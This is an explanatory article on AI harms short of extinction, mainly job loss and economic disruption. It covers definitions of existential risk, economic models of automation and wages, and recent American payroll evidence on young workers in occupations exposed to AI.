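# AI harms short of extinction: job loss, economic disruption and how much priority they deserve

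## What counts as a serious AI harm if it does not end in extinction?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do serious damage without killing everyone. Employers can use it to replace workers or hold down their pay, criminals can use it for fraud, and a landlord who relies on a biased system may turn away good tenants. If machines did much of the paid work in an economy, livelihoods could disappear faster than workers and governments could adapt. Some researchers also fear that a future system far more capable than people could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. People who study AI disagree about how much attention and money the smaller harms deserve compared with that possibility. Much of the disagreement is about facts and values, but some of it arises because writers often use "catastrophic", "existential" and "extinction" interchangeably.

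### The dispute of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, began with harms he said people had already seen, including disinformation, housing discrimination and fraud. He said that perhaps the biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers. According to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Blumenthal then read out Altman's view that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

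Altman had not meant jobs. The words come from his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which compares superhuman machine intelligence with an engineered virus. He thought the virus more certain to come, but unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe". At the hearing, he still answered the question about work. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would automate some jobs away entirely and that better ones would follow. CNN (2023) quoted him as leaving it "mostly" to government to reduce the impact. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him and expected AI to replace a large fraction of human jobs in the long run, then remarked that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear. Altman conceded that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". A commentary in The Japan Times (2023) noted the contrast between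 the senator's fear and Altman's, and observed that the senators seemed to accept his assurance about jobs.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), announced a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, the heads of the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not mention work or wages. But its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and said the statement was kept short to make the most severe ones easier to discuss.

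People have since taken four positions. On the extinction-first view, even a small chance of losing humanity's whole future outweighs any harm from which people can recover. Those who put present harms first, as the journal Nature did in a 2023 editorial, say that people AI is already hurting have the stronger claim. A third group wants action on both immediate risks and the threat to human existence, as Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, urged in the press release. A fourth group thinks the two are one problem, because economic and social harms could themselves end in a permanent catastrophe. These harms could pile up until a shock brings society down (accumulative risk), or they could slowly take influence away from people (gradual disempowerment).

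That last position makes Blumenthal's question, which social media users mocked at the time, look more sensible. Two years later, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone called the mockery reasonable but then asked whether mass job loss and extinction were really so different.

### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

Extinction risk, the narrowest of the terms, is the risk that no human beings remain. Existential risk is broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the term its standard meaning, applied it in *Existential Risks* (2002) to any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Potential here means everything that humanity and its descendants might still achieve.

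Humanity could survive and still lose its long-term potential. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists three classes of outcome besides extinction. Humanity might stagnate for ever, for instance after a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. It might reach the height of its technological powers in a form so badly and permanently flawed that people realise little of what was possible. Or it might reach that height without such flaws but ruin its prospects afterwards. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has a simpler list: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated collapse with a ruined planet on which people live as foragers for ever, and dystopia with "a world in chains" under a totalitarian regime.

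A harm can stop short of extinction and still be existential. Suppose a dictatorship gains control of the whole world and has surveillance so good that nobody can ever overthrow it. Billions of people live on, and the economy may even grow, but this is an existential catastrophe because humanity permanently loses the better future it could have had. Bostrom listed a stable, repressive world government among the existential risks, and thought a small group might establish one if it controlled the first superintelligent machine.

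Suppose AI sets off a worldwide depression that lasts ten years. Unemployment ruins hundreds of millions of families, and some people die of hunger or untreated illness. This disaster could be far worse to live through than a mild but permanent dictatorship, but it is non-existential because humanity could in principle recover. Bostrom classed even major global recessions as "endurable" risks, together with a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable or "not very serious", and that such events could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted peoples. The term describes humanity's prospects, so an endurable disaster can still do permanent harm to individuals. For example, a worker who loses a career at 55 may never get it back, even if the economy recovers.

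Global catastrophe is a looser term for disasters that are vast but need not be permanent. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used it for risks that could bring death and destruction on a global scale. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, counts a global but reversible collapse of civilisation as a global catastrophe, and calls a catastrophe existential only if it is irreversible. The Senate bill summarised in ProPublica's *S.4488* (2022) did not make this distinction. It defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization", which covers both a ten-year depression and the end of civilisation. Congress used both terms in December 2022, when it ordered a federal assessment of "global catastrophic and existential risk", according to the text published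 by GovInfo. A wave of layoffs in one industry or a recession in one country is neither a global catastrophe nor an existential one, but it can still be a serious harm.

The line between existential and lesser catastrophes is blurred. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) found it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. It is unsettled, for example, whether to judge a catastrophe by its actual outcome or by the prospects at the time. A depression that nearly destroyed democracy everywhere might count as existential by its prospects but not by its outcome, if the world later recovered through luck. Bostrom also accepted that the concept depends partly on a value judgment. In a rich, fully automated world, people might live comfortably but decide nothing of importance. Whether humanity would have lost its potential there depends on how much self-government matters,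 which economists cannot settle with data.

### Comparing one harm with another

Bostrom rated risks by scope, severity and probability. Scope ranges from one person, to a region or group, to all of humanity, to later generations as well. Severity ranges from barely noticeable to endurable to crushing, by which he meant death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. On this scale, a recession in one country is local and endurable. A temporary global tyranny is dreadful for the people alive at the time, but it is not an existential risk because later generations escape it.

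For economic harm, it helps to separate these dimensions further and ask how many people a harm reaches, how badly it hurts them, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Bostrom counted duration as part of scope and permanence as part of severity, but someone can be ruined by a brief spell of unemployment or only mildly hurt by one that never ends. Probability matters too, and Bostrom's earlier paper adds that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if people can do something to change its probability. He deliberately left out how near a harm is in time, because he assumed that the value of a life does not depend on when someone lives it. Nearness still matters to governments, because a harm that has begun leaves evidence and its victims can vote.

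Researchers more often sort AI risks into just two boxes, as Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes. In one they put existential risks; in the other, "social" or "ethical" risks such as discrimination, disinformation and the displacement of workers, which they take to be limited and recoverable. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which Hinton called his own concerns different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The two boxes hide large differences among the harms in the second one:

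| Harm | People affected | Severity | Duration and reversibility | Probability and nearness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | One occupation or age group; most workers if automation becomes very broad | Lost income and standing, at worst ruin | Months to decades; economies recover more reliably than individual workers | Near; experts dispute the scale |
| Inequality | Whole countries, and the gap between rich and poor ones | Endurable for most people, grave for the poorest | Can last generations; taxes and transfers can reduce it | Plausible; likely to build slowly |
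| Financial disruption | One country or the world economy | Endurable for most people, ruinous for some | Usually years; recoverable in principle | Uncertain; could come suddenly |
| Discrimination | Members of particular groups | From a nuisance to a lost home or job | Developers can repair a system more easily than victims can repair a loss | Already happening |
| Disinformation | Individuals up to whole electorates | Slight for most individuals, grave if it decides an election | People can correct a falsehood quickly; trust returns slowly | Already happening; total effect uncertain |

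Work and the economy are the main case here, partly because job loss can range from a single redundancy to a world in which almost nobody's labour is worth paying for. It may also make other dangers worse. Ord told Fitch that mass unemployment caused by AI could be a "risk factor", something that need not destroy humanity's future itself but raises the chance that something else will. He was thinking of distressed nations turning to radical policies and opportunistic politicians, and of societies becoming less able to deal with an existential threat. He acknowledged that economists disagree about whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

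### Where expert assessments put job loss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio chairs, is the broadest international review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes labour-market effects, along with risks to human autonomy, as systemic, meaning that they result from the "widespread deployment" of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, to refer to large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

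Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by cause, not size. They class loss of control over AI, the usual route to extinction in the literature, as a malfunction. Job loss is a systemic risk, and it can occur without any malfunction or criminal use, when a system does exactly what its buyer wanted. This makes it awkward to regulate, because the applications that put workers at risk are often the same ones that raise productivity. Systemic harms could range from a few bad years for copywriters to something close to an existential catastrophe, if machines took over nearly all work.

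A harm's absence from the 2026 edition does not show that it is unimportant, either. The previous edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The 2026 team kept labour-market effects but narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving broader concerns to other bodies such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

A November 2026 assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, places changes in employment under "social cognition and structural risks". It rates the current harm in that category as limited, with effects that accumulate over time. Job loss could therefore rank near the top of a list of harms if judged by what its accumulated effects might become, even though it would rank near the bottom by present damage alone.

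### The economic vocabulary

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed. These figures are not forecasts of job losses, though readers often take them that way. A translator whose clients switch to software and a doctor who finishes paperwork in half the time may both have exposed jobs, but only the translator's job is at risk.

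Displacement is the loss of work because a machine now does the task. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and Altman told senators that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs". If a machine takes over a fifth of a worker's tasks, the worker may keep the job, or four people may end up doing the work that five did before.

Employment can shrink because hiring falls or because separations rise, meaning that more workers leave their jobs, through layoffs or by choice. If a firm has 100 employees, and ten leave every year and are replaced, then a year after it stops hiring it will have 90 employees without having dismissed anyone. The people harmed are those the firm would otherwise have hired. Many of them will be entry-level workers at the start of their careers, and a count of layoffs doesn't include them.

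The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay, while the rest goes to the owners of capital. If an economy produces 100 units of income and workers receive 60, the labour share is 60%. Suppose AI raises income to 120 while every worker keeps the same job and the same pay. The labour share falls to 50%, and owners receive all of the gain. Bengio and colleagues list this shift of earnings from labour to capital among the ways AI could widen inequality.

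## How could AI reduce the demand for human work?

Most jobs are bundles of tasks, so economists who study automation usually start from tasks rather than whole jobs. An accounting clerk, for example, enters invoices, chases late payments, sorts out discrepancies and explains the figures to clients. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) applies the best-known model of this kind to American data. In that model, technology can both destroy and create work.

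Suppose a machine can enter invoices more cheaply than a clerk. The firm uses the machine instead of the clerk, and this displacement effect by itself lowers the demand for workers. But bookkeeping also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend their savings on something else. This productivity effect raises demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken. Over time, people also invent new tasks, such as auditing the invoice software. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, because new tasks at which people have an advantage bring labour back into production.

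In their model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, but automation raises it only if the productivity gain outweighs the displacement. Workers therefore fare worst when a machine is barely cheaper than the people it replaces. It displaces just as many people as a much better machine would, but customers save almost nothing and have little extra to spend.

### When cheaper products mean more jobs

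For a single industry, a short formula gives the balance between these effects. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, considers an industry that is a small part of the economy. Let L be the number of workers and A the output of each, so that the industry produces A × L. Competition pushes the price p down to the labour cost of one unit, which is the wage divided by A. Customers buy a quantity D(p), which depends on the price. Since the industry produces what customers buy,

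L = D(p) / A.

Employment equals the amount customers want at the going price, D(p), divided by what one worker can produce, A. Better technology raises A, which reduces the workers needed per unit, but it also lowers the price and so raises D(p). Employment grows if the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1.

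If AI cuts the labour needed to translate a page by 40%, and labour is the only cost, the price of a page falls to 0.6 times its old level. With a constant price elasticity of demand e, customers then buy 0.6^(−e) times as many pages. Each page needs 0.6 times as much labour as before, so employment becomes 0.6 × 0.6^(−e), or 0.6^(1 − e), times its old level. A translation industry that had 100 workers would then employ about 77 if e = 0.5, 100 if e = 1, and 167 if e = 2.

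| Price elasticity (e) | Workers, if labour is the only cost | Workers, if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77 | 67 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 |
| 2 | 167 | 94 |

The last column shows how much the first assumption matters. If labour is only half of the cost, a 40% saving in labour lowers the price by just 20%, and the industry loses jobs even with an elasticity of 2. The elasticity would have to be about 2.3 to keep employment unchanged. AI also costs money, which makes the price cut smaller still. A firm with few competitors may keep the saving as profit, in which case the price stays the same, customers buy no more, and employment falls by the full 40%.

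The example also holds wages and incomes fixed, leaves out jobs that appear in other industries, and assumes that new customers arrive as soon as the price falls. It doesn't cover who gets the new jobs. It assumes, too, that people do the remaining 60% of the work on every additional page. If AI replaces translators completely, extra demand for translation creates no jobs for them.

Demand can also become less elastic as people get enough of a product. When the price of cloth falls, someone with one shirt buys more, but someone with a full wardrobe buys hardly any more. Bessen's very rough estimates for the United States put the elasticity for cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. In the nineteenth century the output of a cotton worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton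 cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills kept hiring. After the Second World War productivity kept rising, but Americans had enough cloth. Makers of broadwoven textiles cut their production workers from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

AI could make legal advice cheaper, and many more people might then buy it, because many who need a lawyer can't afford one. Making payslips cheaper to produce probably wouldn't increase demand in the same way, since a company needs each one only once.

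### The tasks that remain

The formula treats all work as alike, but AI takes over particular tasks, and a worker's prospects depend heavily on which tasks remain. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%, which could expand to fill the day. The economist Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asked when this would be true and when the job would shrink instead. The answer depends partly on demand. If a lawyer needs only a tenth of the time for each case and labour is the only cost, the profession stays the same size only if clients bring ten times as many cases. If the elasticity of demand were 0.5, the profession would lose about two thirds of its members.

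The last 10% may also become more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study production in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly spoils the whole product. Suppose a lawyer has two essential tasks and does each with a quality equal to the share of the day spent on it. Half a day on each gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If software takes over one task at a quality of 0.5, the lawyer can spend all day on the other, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The service is twice as good, and the lawyer is now the bottleneck on which the rest of it depends. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism and find that labour income can rise under partial automation. They conclude that the usual exposure scores, which add up each task's risk, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

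Their model also implies that firms can adopt AI suddenly. In the example, software with a quality of 0.2 would make the service worse, so the firm doesn't use it. Once the quality passes 0.25, the firm gives it the whole task. Slow improvement in AI can therefore change a workplace very little for years and then a great deal at once.

Even where a bottleneck pays well, fewer people may qualify to work at it. Gans draws here on research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. When software takes over routine bookkeeping, accounting clerks are left with awkward cases and difficult clients, so their pay can rise while their number falls. When software instead takes over the most demanding part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment may rise while pay falls. Higher pay in an exposed occupation therefore doesn't prove that the people who used to work in it are better off.

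People may also lose tasks that they do better than AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the steps AI performs tend to come in chains, and that AI is more likely to perform a step if it already performs the one next to it. A person may be better than AI at checking a figure halfway through a report, but the disruption of stopping for the check may outweigh the benefit.

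### Why beginners may be hit first

Beginners are badly placed to benefit from bottlenecks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that this is because they bring mostly codified knowledge, which is knowledge that somebody has written down, such as the rules of a programming language or the steps in a tax return. This knowledge is the core of formal education, and AI developers can train their systems on enormous amounts of it. Beginners have less tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words. For example, an engineer who has looked after a program for ten years may know which part will break if anyone touches it, and may never have written that down.

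A new graduate has plenty of knowledge from formal education but little from experience. Senior staff used to give graduates routine work that was easy to check, and then corrected the results. AI can now produce many of those first drafts for senior staff to correct, so it replaces some of the graduates' work while helping senior staff with theirs. If the firm has no more work than before, it needs fewer new graduates. This would fit what Brynjolfsson and colleagues see in American payrolls, where young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind, mainly through weaker hiring. They don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

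The theory could be wrong about beginners. If AI supplied the expertise, a newcomer might do work that once required years of practice, which is Autor and Thompson's second case. Firms also need future senior workers, and people acquire tacit knowledge largely by doing junior work. But a firm that trains a beginner may lose that person to a rival, so each firm has some reason to leave the training to others.

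### Comparative advantage and a living wage

So far, people have remained better than machines at something. If that stopped being true, a common reassurance is that comparative advantage would still leave people with work. David Ricardo used this principle in the early nineteenth century to explain why a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade. The economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of the argument in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, in which people are to AI as ants are to people. Even a vastly superior AI has opportunity costs, since time it spends on one job is time lost to another, so it might still gain from trading with people.

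Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or 20 lesson plans, and a person can write one of either. In the time it takes to write a lesson plan, the system could write five reports and the person only one, so total output is higher if the person writes lesson plans. But no school will pay the person more for a plan than it would pay for the system's. If the system costs $2 an hour, a plan costs 10 cents, and the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour. If the system costs $600 an hour because there is so much valuable work for it elsewhere, the person can earn up to $30 an hour.

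Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that employing a person makes sense at some wage, but that wage may not cover food and rent. Whether it does depends on how scarce machines are relative to the work available for them, and the two main economic models of full automation treat this scarcity differently.

### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform every task people can. The model divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, roughly the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of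 another.

As long as many tasks lie above the line, where only people can do them, workers are scarce and wages are high. Moving the line up lets plentiful machines take over work from scarce people, which raises output and pushes wages up. But it also leaves the same number of workers with fewer human-only tasks to share, which pushes wages down. With a fixed stock of machines, wages first rise and then fall as the line moves up. Eventually too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everyone, so some people have to compete with machines directly, and all workers earn only what a machine earns.

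With K units of capital and L of labour, that point comes when machines can do a share K / (K + L) of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, the share is 10/11, or about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of this case, wages rise ever faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon drop by about 85%, while there are still tasks that no machine can do.

Investment can delay or prevent the collapse, because more machines make workers relatively scarce again. The long-run result depends on whether automation or capital accumulation is faster. Korinek and Suh considered what happens if machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year. Under their assumptions about saving, productivity and other factors, faster automation makes wages grow faster until it reaches 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow,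 but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages collapse. These thresholds depend on the assumptions, so they are not estimates for any real economy. Korinek and Suh then simulated four scenarios. The AGI scenarios use timelines of 20 and 5 years, taken from Hinton's 2023 guess about when AGI might arrive.

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | There are always harder tasks; machines take over 1% of the remaining ones each year | Rise for ever, while output grows by about 2% a year |
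| Baseline AGI | Complexity has an upper limit; machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Complexity has an upper limit; machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

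In the two AGI scenarios output eventually grows by 18% a year, so wages collapse in the middle of a boom.

Korinek and Suh also vary the model, with mixed results for workers. If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, capital cannot accumulate indefinitely. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, giving this resource a weight of 10% in production makes wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarcer than machines. But if AI speeds up research, everything becomes more productive, and wages can rise rapidly even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both forces are plausible, but do not combine them in one model. Society might also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing even when full automation was technically possible.

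Everyone in the model works, whatever the pay, so weak demand for labour lowers wages. In a country with a minimum wage or unemployment benefits, much of the effect would be unemployment instead. Average pay could then be misleading. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income can collapse near full automation because people fill fewer and fewer jobs, even while average pay in the remaining jobs holds up or rises.

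### An economy that no longer needs people

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) focuses more on where the economy ends up. He assumes that some finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines it controls, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

Many readers will think the first premise is false for nurses or therapists. Restrepo answers that enough computing can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI system with the skill of the world's best doctors and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child away from it because it was not human. Such care might need an impractical amount of computing, but in his model that makes the work expensive to automate rather than impossible.

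Restrepo then divides work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests this might include hospitality, design and the arts. He proves that computing power will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

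Machines might take on people's work even where Ricardo's principle suggests the two should specialise. Suppose only people produced energy. The size of the workforce would fix the supply of energy while everything else expanded, so energy would soon hold back the whole economy. It would then make sense to move some computing power into energy, even if computers had a greater relative advantage elsewhere.

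Wages in this economy depend on the cost of the computing that could do the same work. If $40 of computing can do an hour of an engineer's work, nobody will pay the engineer more than $40 for that hour. Work that only humans still do pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise someone would automate it. Wages stay positive but no longer rise with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 10^25 to 10^28 for eight billion people. The world's computers might one day perform 10^54.

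Restrepo also proves that total wages will not be lower than they were before AI. If they were, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old pay. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them, and the result no longer holds. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, because AI would also help to expand the supply of these resources.

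This appears to contradict Korinek and Suh's wage collapse largely because the baselines differ. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, too, wages after the collapse equal those in an economy where machines do nothing. Their "capital" includes factories and power plants as well as computers, so this is a very low floor. Workers could be better off than they would be without any machines and still be far poorer than they were five years earlier.

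Restrepo's guarantee also covers workers only as a group, and the effect on individuals depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when they can afford the computing for it. Workers then have time to move to other work, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they automate a task as soon as developers find out how. Workers whose last remaining task is automated this way take an immediate pay cut, while those whose tasks have not yet been automated can earn large but temporary premiums.

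### What earlier technologies can tell us

Many economists would reply that such predictions have been made before and that every earlier technology created more work than it destroyed. The record largely supports them for whole economies over long periods. When power looms arrived, weavers kept working, but they looked after several looms and fixed faults. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. He also notes that forecasts of technological unemployment have consistently missed the major new sources of demand.

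The record does not support the claim for every industry, as the textile mills show, or for every period. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 paper, US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades partly because displacement had sped up and new tasks offset less of it. Productivity growth had also slowed. New tasks have usually arrived, but the task model does not guarantee that they will arrive in time or in sufficient number.

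The labour-market analyst Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, though he expects a lot of unpleasant disruption, most of it within existing roles. He thinks pessimists neglect demand, and he asks those who predict both very rapid growth and mass unemployment what all the new output would be for. This is a good objection while AI does only part of the work, because people with more to spend will create jobs for others, but it is much weaker near full automation. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, households consume or invest everything the economy produces, but wages still collapse because machines can do the additional work.

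Whether AI will follow the old pattern depends partly on how general it is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that people stayed employed and real wages rose through earlier waves of technology because human capabilities are general. A power loom could only weave, so a displaced weaver could look for work that no machine could do. An AI system that can replace a bookkeeper may also be able to do the next office job the bookkeeper applies for. Bessen expected automation to remain mostly partial for another ten or twenty years, because the AI of 2019 failed badly at many things people do. That premise is now much weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on economically valuable tasks, and the systems have improved since.

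The speed of progress also matters, but faster progress doesn't necessarily destroy more jobs. In Bessen's model, it creates jobs faster if demand is elastic and people still do part of the work. But the model describes one small industry in an otherwise unchanging economy. If AI automates tasks in most industries at once, investment has to keep pace across the whole economy, and workers have fewer unaffected industries to move to.

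The historical argument may be weakest in its reliance on new tasks. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old mental tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer, judging it and trying again, all of which people could do long before such systems existed. If AI can already do the component tasks, it may be able to do a new job as soon as the job exists, in which case there would be no reinstatement effect for workers. One could reply that combining tasks is sometimes harder than doing them separately, or that customers will want a person to take responsibility.

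We can't tell from past wages whether AI will reduce the demand for human work. Korinek and Suh regard the last 200 years as the phase in which workers are scarce, and in their model wages can rise strongly during that phase until shortly before they collapse. The demand will depend on how many tasks AI still can't do, or people refuse to give it, once it has taken over the easier ones.

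## Has AI cost people their jobs so far?

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. In the United States, where economists have done most of the research, total employment has kept growing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But young people have struggled for several years to find first jobs in occupations exposed to AI, and AI may be part of the reason. Economists can't easily tell how much AI has contributed, because ChatGPT came out when interest rates were rising and technology firms were cutting back after a hiring boom.

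### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with over 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who revised their study in August 2026, followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Their main exposure scores come from GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could automate each task.

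Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It also rose in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, but only by about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed group had 89 at the end and the less exposed group had 110, so employment in the exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace.

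The 19% gap combines an 11% fall in the number of young people in exposed occupations with growth that didn't happen, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Attributing the whole gap to AI also assumes that exposed occupations would otherwise have grown as fast as the others. The least exposed jobs include a lot of manual work, cleaning and health care, so if hospitals hire more young care assistants, the gap widens even if nothing changes for young programmers.

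Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the same exposed occupations, which gives some reason to suspect AI. If banks and software firms just had less work, experienced staff would probably have suffered too, though perhaps less. The gap among young workers has also kept growing, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

Few of the young people behind these numbers seem to have lost a job to AI. Since 2022, hiring and separations have both slowed for all age groups. For young workers, hiring slowed more in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, while separations fell at least as much.

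Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at what people use AI for, drawing on an Anthropic index that matches conversations with its model Claude to occupational tasks. The index separates "automative" use, in which Claude largely does the task, from "augmentative" use, in which it helps a person do it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where automative use was one standard deviation higher (roughly, a typical difference between occupations). The gap was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for people over 40. Augmentative use was not linked to falling employment, and among workers over 40 it was linked to slightly faster growth.

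The researchers consider this their most direct evidence of how AI might be affecting employment. It fits the theory that AI replaces beginners' work and helps experienced staff with theirs. But the index covers only one company's product, and Claude itself does the classifying. An occupation may also have a high automative share because its work is routine, in which case employers might have been cutting back on beginners even without AI.

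### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign that employers were offering beginners lower pay, as they might if they wanted fewer of them. Young recruits' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, and differences in pay growth were small compared with the gap in employment. However, the study's records cover only base pay, not the bonuses and shares that make up much of the income in some exposed jobs.

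Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, found almost the opposite in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's usage data. In the occupations where people used Claude most, they report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, with no significant effect for top earners.

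Edlich and Slok interpret this as firms keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. Their figures for service workers could have other explanations, since the pandemic disrupted low-wage work more than most and pay growth there might have slowed after 2023 without AI. Their averages also cover workers of all ages, so a fall in junior hiring could easily be missed. Both studies found that overall employment in exposed occupations has held up, but they don't settle how AI has affected pay.

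### Evidence from outside ADP

Large firms and workers in exposed occupations make up a larger share of the ADP sample than of the American economy. Job titles were missing for about 30% of the sample, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same workers' records in other months. Because they followed a fixed set of firms, they also missed young people who went to work for new ones, although the results were similar when they let firms enter and leave.

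They checked whether the gap exists nationally using the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the national survey, the difference was only 2 points, which was within the margin of error.

Most of this disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where ADP showed a gap of 7 points but the most exposed occupations in the survey grew faster by about 25 points. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of this difference. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was nearly the same in both sources, at 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the survey. The fall in junior employment therefore looks real in white-collar industries,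 but the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the country as a whole.

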